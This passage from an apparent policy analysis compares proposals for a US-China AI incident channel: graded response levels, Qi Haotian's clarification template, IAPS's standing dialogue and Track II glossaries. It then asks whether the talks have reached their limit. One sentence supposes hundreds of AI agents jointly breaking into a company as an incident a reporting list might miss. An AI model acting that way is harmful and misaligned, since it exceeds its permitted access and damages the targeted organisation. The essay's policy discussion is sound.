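| IAPS's risk and incident dialogue | Vocabulary and reporting rule | Where to set the threshold |
| Qi's incident template | Reporting rule | When a state must use it |
| Track II glossaries | Vocabulary | Which definition applies when the two differ |

The joint classification Kahl proposed in his reply to Sisson would have both countries rate failures on the same criteria. They might rate a failure as low-risk, high-volume and expected within the next year, but those ratings alone would not settle how urgent it was.

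The Chinese security analyst Liu Chong favours graded response levels over fixed red lines. For example, the lowest of four levels might require a written question, the next a call between officials, the next a joint investigation and the highest a call between leaders. A small mistake in classifying an incident would then change the response only slightly, whereas with a red line it could decide between silence and a crisis. But four levels would give the governments three boundaries to argue about instead of one, and a state might deliberately keep its provocations just below one of them.

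Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, would keep some red lines but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step and agree on what neither will accept. This would be a good way to add the detail the 2024 nuclear statement lacks. But his tiers are mainly for civilian risks, and he doesn't explain how experts would rank, say, an unreliable model against a convincing deepfake.

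IAPS proposes a standing dialogue for developing shared definitions and taxonomies, exchanging information routinely, establishing notification procedures and reviewing incidents. Officials would work in subgroups with industry and cybersecurity representatives, covering military and non-military AI. The proposal is mostly a design for an institution, which would have to work out its own scale for ranking hazards. The routine exchanges could make that easier, since officials who had compared ten minor incidents would have some idea of what the other side considers serious.

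Qi Haotian's short template for clarifying anomalies comes closest to what duty officers could use immediately. It has no threshold, but the governments could add a rule that either may ask about an incident and the other must reply within, for example, three hours. The state that felt threatened would decide what was important enough to ask about. This would work for a sunken ship or a broken network, but not for an error that only the state responsible had noticed.

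In the same collection, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University suggests a related rule for responding to crises. When AI-generated material inflames a crisis, the two governments would take a few hours to consult each other and verify the material before issuing a political response. Dong argues that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything still unclear. A delay would help whatever the cause of the incident, so the governments would not need to rank the causes first. They would still have to agree on when the delay applies.

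The Track II glossaries are narrower but more detailed. Brookings explains that the American and Chinese teams wrote separate definitions so that each could understand exactly what the other meant. Official negotiators could start from these, since an American who knows how Chinese experts define a term can at least anticipate a misunderstanding. But an incident threshold needs a shared definition. If each side applies its own definition of a "serious" incident, one may not report an event that the other expects to hear about.

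The most practical combination would probably be Qi's template, a short list of incidents that both sides must report, and the later reviews that IAPS recommends. The list would be a partial ranking, agreed case by case. AI changes quickly, so the list could miss new kinds of incident. A list written in June 2026 might well have left out hundreds of agents breaking into a company together, because few diplomats would have thought of it.

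### Whether the talks are near their limit

So far, the two governments have agreed to create the incident channel and have endorsed human control as a safeguard. They have not announced a shared list of hazards, a ranking method, common data or a ranking. The undefined threshold gives some support to the weak reading of Sisson's claim, because the lack of a common scale now affects whether the channel will be useful.

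Some experts doubt that the talks will go much further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

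Others also have modest expectations. Chan considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua expert who called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and preferred to focus on narrow areas where interests overlap.

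There are some signs that McGuire was too pessimistic. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but the meeting went ahead. If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders also extended their understanding from nuclear weapons to military operations more generally, going beyond what they announced in September. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but by November he was promising joint ones.

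However, these are mostly statements of intention, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that same week that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bilateral guardrails could be consistent with that position, but a government that holds it may resist any commitment that restricts its own systems. A written definition of an incident would be better evidence of progress, because each government could then accuse the other of neglecting a duty it had accepted.
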